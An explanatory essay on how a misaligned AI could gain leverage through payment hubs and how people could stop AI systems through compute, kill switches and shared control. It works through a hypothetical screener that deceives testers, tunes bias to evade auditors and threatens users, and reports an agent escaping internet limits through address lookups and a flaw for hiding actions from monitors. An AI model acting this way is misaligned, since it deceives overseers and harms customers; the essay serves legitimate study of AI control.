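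A system can pass tests without sharing its developers' aims. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a system is trained to find the exit of a maze. If a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze, the system may learn to look for green arrows, and the mistake appears only in a maze where the arrow is somewhere else. A payment screener rewarded whenever reviewers agree with its alerts could similarly learn to send them the alerts that are easiest to agree with. It would seem to perform well until someone checked the payments it had let through.

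That system has not deceived anyone on purpose. Carlsmith describes a more worrying case, in which a system with long-term aims understands that it is being tested. Deployment would give it more influence, so it has a reason to behave well until then, whatever its aims are.

Narayanan and Kapoor think organizations would catch most dangerous systems long before giving them important decisions. They point out that a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them as quickly as possible would never get a more responsible job. They also argue that AI spreads slowly where mistakes could have serious consequences. When they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, they found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

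A sepsis prediction tool used in hospitals shows the limits of testing. Epic, a maker of medical records software, developed the tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which would not be known when a prediction was needed. Outsiders discovered the problem after the tool was in use, but this was an ordinary error, and a system that was trying to hide its mistakes would be harder to catch.

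Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem. Unlike the victims of a human deceiver, developers can examine a system's internal workings, and they can use other AI systems to look for lies. Carlsmith agrees that AI may help, but doubts that success with simple systems guarantees success with systems much cleverer than their examiners.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect a person to approve every decision, because that person either becomes a "rubber stamp" or loses out to a less safe competitor. Kulveit and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, make almost the same point. But Narayanan and Kapoor think audits, automatic cut-offs and close monitoring can replace individual approval, and they expect market forces to encourage these measures. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo, which had a strong safety culture, did better than Cruise, which lost its licence.

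Market forces work less well in payment screening than in cars, but better than in social media, where Narayanan and Kapoor admit they have worked badly. A bank can be fined for missing a sanctions match, so it has a strong incentive to check. But a payment wrongly delayed for a day mostly harms the customer, who may never learn why.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's effects could be gradual at first even if AI is not a normal technology. Slow adoption gives hub operators time to learn, but it does not show that they will never hand over control. Banks already let AI rank alerts and sometimes approve payments, so an AI system could plausibly come to direct part of a hub's work. Directing an entire hub would require much more trust than any operator is known to have given an AI system.

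An AI system may be able to influence a whole network without directing a hub in the usual sense. If most banks screened payments with one developer's model, an unintended bias in the model would affect all of them, even if each bank ran its own copy and could overrule it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a similar case, in which an AI agent controls almost every consumer device. They regard that degree of concentration as a bigger problem than AI accidents and recommend decentralization.

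### Keeping the position

Carlsmith uses the word "correction" for noticing that a system is seeking power and stopping it. This might be easy if a laboratory saw a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, but it would be much harder if the system had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. He thinks human efforts might well prevent a catastrophe but does not consider this guaranteed. He notes that weaker systems are more likely to misbehave where people can catch them, which could give developers a warning before stronger ones arrive.

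The Hugging Face intrusion fits the hopeful part of this account, since the agents' access lasted days. But those agents broke in, whereas an AI system that a hub had installed to screen payments would have authorized access, and its operator would be paying to keep it running.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could oversee such work closely, because AI systems would do too much of it too quickly. Reviewers might need other AI systems to understand the records. That would help if the reviewing system were reliable, but it could miss the same problems as the system it reviews if both were trained on similar data.

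Routine replacement would be a problem even for a misaligned system that nobody suspected. Developers often replace their models within a year or two, and the next model might have different aims. A screener that expected to gain something in ten years would need to shape its successor or secure the gain some other way before it was replaced. Carlsmith considers aims that extend far into the future the most dangerous kind, because they leave more time for power to become useful. Frequent replacement makes those aims harder to pursue through a single job at a hub.

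An AI system also needs computers to run on, which somebody else usually owns. It would keep its position more easily by doing useful work than by resisting removal. The least tested part of the argument is how long it could stay, because the best evidence comes from agents that were not trying to stay.

### A payment screener with its own aims

Suppose a large payment hub uses an AI system to look for fraud and sanctions violations. The system reads every payment and can hold one until a person reviews it. It is misaligned and wants influence over some of the hub's users, but its operator thinks it is working normally. It could quietly collect information, bias its decisions or make open threats:

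| | What it gains | When people would probably notice | How they could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| It only reads | Knowledge of who pays whom | Perhaps never, unless it acts on what it learns | They have no reason to respond |
| It skews who is flagged | Delays for some users and easier passage for others | Within a month if the bias is large, after a year or more if it is small | Test, retrain or replace it |
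| It threatens openly | Concessions, if the target complies | Immediately | Refuse, switch it off or use another route |

A system that only reads is doing what the hub installed it to do, and it learns which companies are running short of money and which suppliers they rely on. The Treasury kept its reading of SWIFT's records secret for years even though many people knew about it, and an AI system would have no colleagues who could tell a newspaper. But the information is useless until the system acts on it, for example by giving someone advice, and that action might leave evidence even if the reading did not. The hub might also have records of the system's reasoning, as OpenAI had for the Hugging Face agents.

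Bias has more direct effects. Suppose a company sends 200 payments a month, and an honest system would hold two of them, or 1%, for review. The misaligned system holds four. Over two months it holds eight of the company's payments instead of the expected four. If the hub has 10,000 similar customers and treats the rest fairly, about 500 of them would have eight or more payments held in that time by chance, so the company would not stand out.

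After a year the company has had 48 holds instead of 24. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce that many for any of the 10,000 customers. An auditor who compares them all would therefore need about a year to find a bias of this size with any confidence, but would find a tenfold bias in the first month. The system has to choose between a larger effect and staying hidden longer.

An auditor could find the bias much sooner by giving the system pairs of test payments that differ only in the customer's name. This works unless the system recognizes the tests and treats them fairly, the kind of deception Carlsmith describes. Tests that look like ordinary payments would be harder for it to recognize.

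The system could also favour a company by letting through payments it ought to hold. The favoured company would have no reason to complain, unlike one whose payments were delayed. If random checks have a 6.5% chance of finding a wrongly cleared payment each day, as in the earlier bank example, they have about an 87% chance of finding at least one within 30 days. But reviewers expect a screening system to miss some payments, so they would probably treat the first one they found as an ordinary error.

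Small biases can grow into exclusion if people act on them. A bank that sees repeated alerts about a customer may close the account to avoid trouble, as banks have dropped customers in countries under sanctions. The bank would then be excluding the customer on the AI system's behalf while believing it had made the decision itself. But the system could not use hidden biases to bargain, because a company that does not know why its payments are late cannot offer anything to make the delays stop.

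By openly threatening to hold all of the company's payments, the system can demand that the company transfer money or change a policy. The company then knows it is under attack and can call the hub. If a complete hold costs $1 million a day and the hub can switch to backup screening in two days, the company would lose $2 million by refusing. A government that could keep the company off the hub for a year could threaten a loss of up to $365 million, if the company found no other route.

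### Why an open threat is hard for an AI system

The company would pay less than the two-day loss, because complying helps only if it ends the threat. An AI system making its first threat has no record of keeping promises, and its operator may switch it off before it can keep this one.

The company must also be able to tell that the sender controls the hold. The system could prove this by stopping a payment and releasing it on cue, but doing so would also show the hub's staff where to look. It could pose as a criminal gang to hide that it is an AI, but the staff would still search for the intruder and might replace the screening system as a precaution.

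States have got targets to comply because the targets could not easily remove them. SWIFT could not remove the US Treasury in 2018, and TSMC could not repeal American export law. A hub's operator could disconnect an AI screening system, at least if the operator has kept a backup. The evidence from states therefore supports the idea that chokepoints produce compliance, but it is little help in predicting whether people would comply with a system they could disconnect.

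Criminals are a closer comparison, and victims do pay them, as Colonial Pipeline did when it could not restore its systems quickly. Hub operators could also become slower to recover. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to stop investing in human skills for any task AI seems likely to take over, even before it can do all of the work. A hub that had cut its staff and backup systems might need weeks instead of days to resume operating without the AI system.

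A threat against the whole hub would also be stronger than one against a single company, because even a short stoppage at a large hub could do serious damage. This gives the system leverage over the operator and the government, but it also gives them a strong reason to take the hub back. A successful stoppage would end the system's useful position there. The system might get one large concession this way, but it could hardly do so repeatedly.

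Quiet reading and bias can succeed even if people would refuse a demand. If each of the other four premises has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, and the chance of compliance is 20%, the quiet route would work about 24% of the time (0.7⁴) and an open demand about 5% (0.7⁴ × 0.2).

These probabilities are invented to show how much the weakest step matters. Narayanan and Kapoor object to serious estimates of this kind because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to derive them from. Even without numbers, a plan that needs every step is less likely to work than one that can skip the hardest. A misaligned system that could choose between such plans would have reason to stay quiet, so an operator who waits for a threat might miss what the system is doing.

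### When people hold the hub

Open threats make more sense if people make them with an AI system's help. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this possibility. A leader who wants to seize power illegally has always needed willing soldiers and officials. If AI systems could do their work, the leader would need far fewer people. The paper warns about systems that obey only the head of an institution, systems with secret loyalties built in by their makers, and powerful systems that only a few people can use.

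That argument is about government power in general, but it would apply to a payment hub. An official who told bank staff to freeze the accounts of every opposition party would risk refusals and leaks, while an obedient AI system would follow the order without objecting. The official would also have most of what a misaligned AI system would lack. The targets would know who the official was, and the official could promise to lift the freeze and might have enough legal authority to keep the hub's owners from disconnecting the system.

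Kulveit and colleagues also argue that automating the police and the army would remove a check on power, because people in those organizations can refuse orders and even a dictator needs their cooperation. Automating a hub would remove a similar check on a smaller scale, since its compliance officers and engineers can object. Farrell and Newman's theory mostly leaves out this safeguard.

A reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued in the comments that such a coup would also make it easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves. The plotters would have to trust the systems completely because they would have too few people to monitor them. If the systems handed power back to the plotters as instructed, the reader added, that would be evidence that alignment had worked, at least in the sense of obedience to the person giving the orders.

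The two dangers are connected but need different safeguards. Making a screening system more obedient reduces the risk that it pursues its own aims, but could also make it more useful to an official who wants to abuse it. Requiring several independent people to approve a large freeze would help against both dangers.

### Making the gains last

Some writers on AI risk cite the Spanish conquests as examples of a small force taking over a large society by capturing its centre. Hernán Cortés seized the Aztec ruler Moctezuma in Tenochtitlan in 1519 and governed through him for several months. Then the city rebelled, Moctezuma died and the Spaniards had to flee. They took the city in 1521 only after a siege, with a mostly Indigenous army. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532, and officials across the empire sent gold on Atahualpa's orders. Pizarro had him killed in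 1533, and by 1536 the new ruler he had backed, Manco Inca, was besieging the Spaniards in Cusco.

Holding the centre gave the Spaniards power only while people elsewhere kept obeying orders from it. They made their conquest last by winning allies and, over decades, building institutions of their own. An AI system that held a hub would face the same problem. Its orders would work only while staff carried them out and banks accepted the hub's messages, and both groups could stop once they knew who was giving the orders.

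An AI system that extracted payments through a hub would not necessarily be able to go on using the money. It would probably have to keep the money somewhere in the same financial system, under someone else's name, and once the victims discovered the scheme, courts and banks could freeze what remained. Russia, for example, still owned its frozen reserves but could not use them. Information is harder to take back. So are copies of the system on computers that nobody has found, which is why Carlsmith treats self-copying as a difficult case for correction.

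Kulveit and colleagues think a misaligned system could make lasting gains without capturing anything. In their scenario, people gradually hand over work in companies, governments and culture because AI does it more cheaply, and these institutions come to depend less on people. They argue that economies and states have served human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that much of the pressure to treat people well would fade with that need.

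They fear that governments funded by taxes on AI companies would become less answerable to their citizens. Their evidence comes partly from oil states. A government that gets most of its money from oil can depend less on its citizens' taxes, and tends to be less answerable to them. Moving the problem to another institution may not help. If a government shared out the wealth produced by AI, for example, citizens would then depend on the government for their income.

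For a hub, this means that nobody would see a need to retake it, because nobody would think they had lost it. The managers would keep their titles and the power to overrule the system, but they might lack the knowledge to use that power well. Subordinates would keep obeying, unlike the Spaniards' subordinates, because many would be AI systems themselves and the rest would see no change in who was in charge.

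Kulveit and colleagues admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process. Their argument is more persuasive about the direction of the pressure than about how far it would go. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of this kind assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. Progress could slow, or a scandal at one hub could lead regulators to require human staff at all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control and to spend more of their working time supervising AI. They think automation makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, so demand for human labor would not disappear.

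Both sides could test their expectations at hubs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. A payment hub could count the payment holds that no person reviewed and measure how long its staff would need to take over from the AI system. If staff regularly overruled the system and could replace it within a day, Narayanan and Kapoor's account would fit that hub better. If they almost never overruled it and needed months to replace it, the hub would have moved towards the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, even if the system had done nothing wrong.

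## The same hubs as a means of stopping an AI system

An AI system runs on chips that someone owns, in a building that needs electricity. If the chips are rented, someone has to keep paying for a cloud account. Companies supply the chips, electricity and cloud services, and governments can give those companies orders. People therefore have power over an AI system through the same hubs that it might use as leverage.

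The ways of cutting a system off differ in speed and precision:

| Supply | Who can cut it off | How soon the system stops | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud account | The cloud company | Within minutes | A copy with another provider |
| Electricity | The utility or the building's owner | At once, or when backup fuel runs out | A copy in another building |
| Payment | A bank or card company | When the provider stops tolerating the unpaid bill | Stolen accounts, prepaid credit |
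| New chips | The seller or an export authority | After years, as the old chips wear out | Chips already sold, smuggling |

Cutting the power to a data centre to stop an AI system would also shut down every other customer's computers there, so a hospital could lose access to its records. Closing the system's cloud account affects only that customer, but this isn't possible if the system runs on its developer's own computers. Outsiders would then need the developer's cooperation or control of the electricity.

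### The case for governing AI through compute

The researcher Tim Hwang pointed out in 2018 that governments could influence AI through compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run it. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could check it against the owner's account of the training.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out the fullest version of the case. It lists four properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models:

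- Large AI projects are detectable, because they need thousands of chips and a lot of power.
- Sellers can exclude a buyer from chips, whereas anyone with a copied file can copy it again.
- Governments can measure computing power.
- A few companies dominate several stages of production, as TSMC and ASML do.

These properties could let governments see who is building advanced AI, influence who gets the means to build it, and enforce rules. The paper also warns that poorly designed controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

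Larger AI projects are easier to detect because they use more power. Including cooling and other equipment, a high-end AI chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts. The 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek's V3 would have needed about 3 megawatts, as much as 2,400 American homes use on average. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would need about 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a grid operator.

Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte of memory. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips have slightly more memory than that and fit in one server. Their combined processing performance is about 126,000 units, roughly 1% of the 12 million at which the American rule of November 2026 starts to require a licence. The case for governing compute to prevent someone from training a new system is therefore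 much stronger than the case for using it to find one copy of an existing system.

Researchers have also proposed having the chips keep records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its calculations, memory use and power consumption. A regulator could adapt these counters and set a maximum under a licence. A more ambitious design would put a second processor in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip to monitor every instruction. But the survey cites an assessment that such mechanisms are at "low technological readiness", with no working prototypes.

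### Checking customers and locating chips

Banks must verify their customers' identities, and some officials want cloud companies to do the same. The US Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers in January 2024, but the Biden administration did not finalize the rule before leaving office. The November 2026 rule's ownership checks cover only links to China and other restricted countries. An AI system that rented servers through a stolen identity or a front company might pass such checks, much as Iran's front companies get past sanctions screening.

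A location check tests whether a chip is where its buyer said it would be. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals travel through optical cable at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its message, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away by cable. A chip sold to Singapore but smuggled to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. The smuggler could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip seem farther away.

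The method is weak over short distances. Hong Kong and Shenzhen are about 30 kilometres apart, which adds 0.3 milliseconds to the round trip, less than the ordinary variation in network delays. A smuggler might also extract the secret key and let another device answer from the approved site. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) addresses the related problem of recognizing an individual chip. Even with a perfect check, the authorities would learn only where a chip is, and they would still need some way to stop whoever is using it.

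No American law required location checks at the start of December 2026. The main proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require chipmakers to track advanced processors and tell the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, 2026). A House committee passed a version in March. The Senate has put the measure in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

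Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported on 3 December that Congress was still considering the legislation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass at as much as 65%.

The committee's text of the Chip Security Act is looser than the word "tracking" suggests. As quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), it gives a deadline of one year after enactment and lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism, and periodic inspections would be enough. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that inspections have to be unannounced, because otherwise an owner can move incriminating chips before the inspectors arrive.

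The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster does not have that assurance in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

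### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It had a stored copy of the web but no permission to use the live internet. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the agent found that the service that looks up internet addresses could still reach the internet, and used lookups to pass questions to a public chatbot. After the chatbot correctly named the capital of France, the agent sent 18 more questions.

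OpenAI reported that its monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company had expected the run to stop automatically, and when it did not, there was confusion about whether to stop it. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause covered only internal work, so ChatGPT and the public API kept running. The company lost research time but could still sell its existing products.

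OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with its models cut off from the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports a pause of 11 days, counting from the day of the incident. OpenAI said it would not resume training the model that had escaped.

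Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, which the company fixed. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has repaired the flaws affecting its safeguards, but the two organizations have not verified this.

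This was OpenAI's second pause in three months. The first, described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Neither pause became a general halt. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra but released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

The September pause is good evidence that a developer can stop its own systems once it notices a problem and decides to act. The agent was running on computers that OpenAI controlled, and there is no report that it tried to prevent the shutdown. The episode provides little evidence about stopping a system that has hidden its behaviour from the monitors or copied itself to someone else's computers.

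OpenAI has since built a faster switch called Control Room, described in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. Every research task has an identifier, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before it produces an answer. If staff have stopped the task, Control Room blocks the request. The model stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

In September, most of the delay came before anyone decided to intervene, so a faster switch alone would have helped little. A monitoring model can now order the stop itself, which may be the more useful change. That saves time but makes the company depend on the monitor's judgement.

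### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once other people have downloaded it. In 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged behind closed ones by about four months on average. If that average held, shutting down a closed model would keep its abilities from the public for only a few months, until an open model matched them. The delay could still be useful, for example for fixing software flaws that the model can exploit.

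An open-weight model still needs compute, but much of the necessary hardware is already privately owned. The Chip Security Act's deadline applies to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad after it takes effect, so a server that has stayed in the same foreign building since 2024 would probably not be covered.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has examined whether AI systems could spread by themselves. It divided self-replication into steps such as getting money and computers, stealing the model's weights, and keeping a copy running. In tests it published in 2025, models could rent cloud servers and copy weights out of poorly secured systems. They had more trouble keeping their copies running and passing identity checks, which suggests that such checks are worth having.

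Scores on these tests rose quickly. The institute cautioned that it had simplified the tasks and that the models were unlikely to replicate themselves under real conditions. Developers have since released much stronger models, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 got past real defences. But the models behind those agents stayed on OpenAI's computers, so the attack did not show whether they could keep running elsewhere.

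### Who should hold the switch

The best argument for a central switch is that, with separate ones, a single provider's failure to act in time can leave a copy running. If an AI system has copies with ten cloud providers, and each provider independently has a 95% chance of acting in time, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%. One surviving copy might be enough for the system to spread again. An authority that could order all ten to act at once would be more likely to succeed, at least against copies it knew about.

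The best argument against such a switch is that anyone who captured it would have the same reach as its intended operators. They could turn off a rival's models, or the AI systems that a hub uses to detect intruders. A misaligned system that captured it could block the order to stop its own copies. Nvidia's chief security officer argued in August 2025 that building such switches into chips would be a gift to hackers.

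Control Room's design deals with part of this problem. If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, no requests reach the models it covers until the service returns. An attacker therefore cannot free the models by disabling it, but could halt the company's frontier research.

The firm running an AI system can act fastest, because it controls the system and sees the alarms, but it also loses the most by stopping. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, announced on 30 November that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to build its successors. He had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter period to competition and investors' demands.

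UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks voluntary measures are insufficient and wants a law that binds every developer. His proposal would let a regulator ban the release of a model it found too dangerous. Anthropic would benefit commercially if its rivals also had to wait, but that does not make the argument wrong.

A state can compel a reluctant firm to stop an AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to limit or shut down a model. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order itself, and officials would get no direct access to its servers. The department could issue an order if, for example, a system sabotaged its own shutdown, or if its unintended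 behaviour caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It covers only systems that took more than $100 million in computing to train and brought their operator at least $500 million in revenue the previous year. The fine for defying an emergency order would be up to $20 million a day. A company at the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day from its model, so it would do better to obey. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day and might find the fine cheaper than a shutdown.

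The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. It would therefore probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough in an emergency. He told Reason that officials were far more likely to misuse it (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026).

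The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June supports both sides. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that the bill's sponsors cited it as a sign of how dangerous new models have become. The suspension also shows that a government can already get a model switched off worldwide without publishing its evidence.

Several states could hold the switch together, so that no single government could use it alone. They would need ways to check each other's compliance, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies methods of verifying and enforcing international AI agreements. The voting rule would matter as much as the technology. Suppose each of three states has a 90% chance of approving a necessary shutdown in time and a 10% chance of backing an abusive one:

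| Who must agree | Necessary shutdown happens | Abusive shutdown happens |
|---|---|---|
| One state acting alone | 90% | 10% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.1% |

With these invented numbers, letting any two of the three states decide is better on both counts than letting one decide alone. Requiring all three nearly eliminates abuse, but it lets one slow or unwilling government block a necessary shutdown. The advantage of two out of three depends on the states making mistakes independently. If all three relied on the same software to assess threats, a single intrusion or error could mislead them all.
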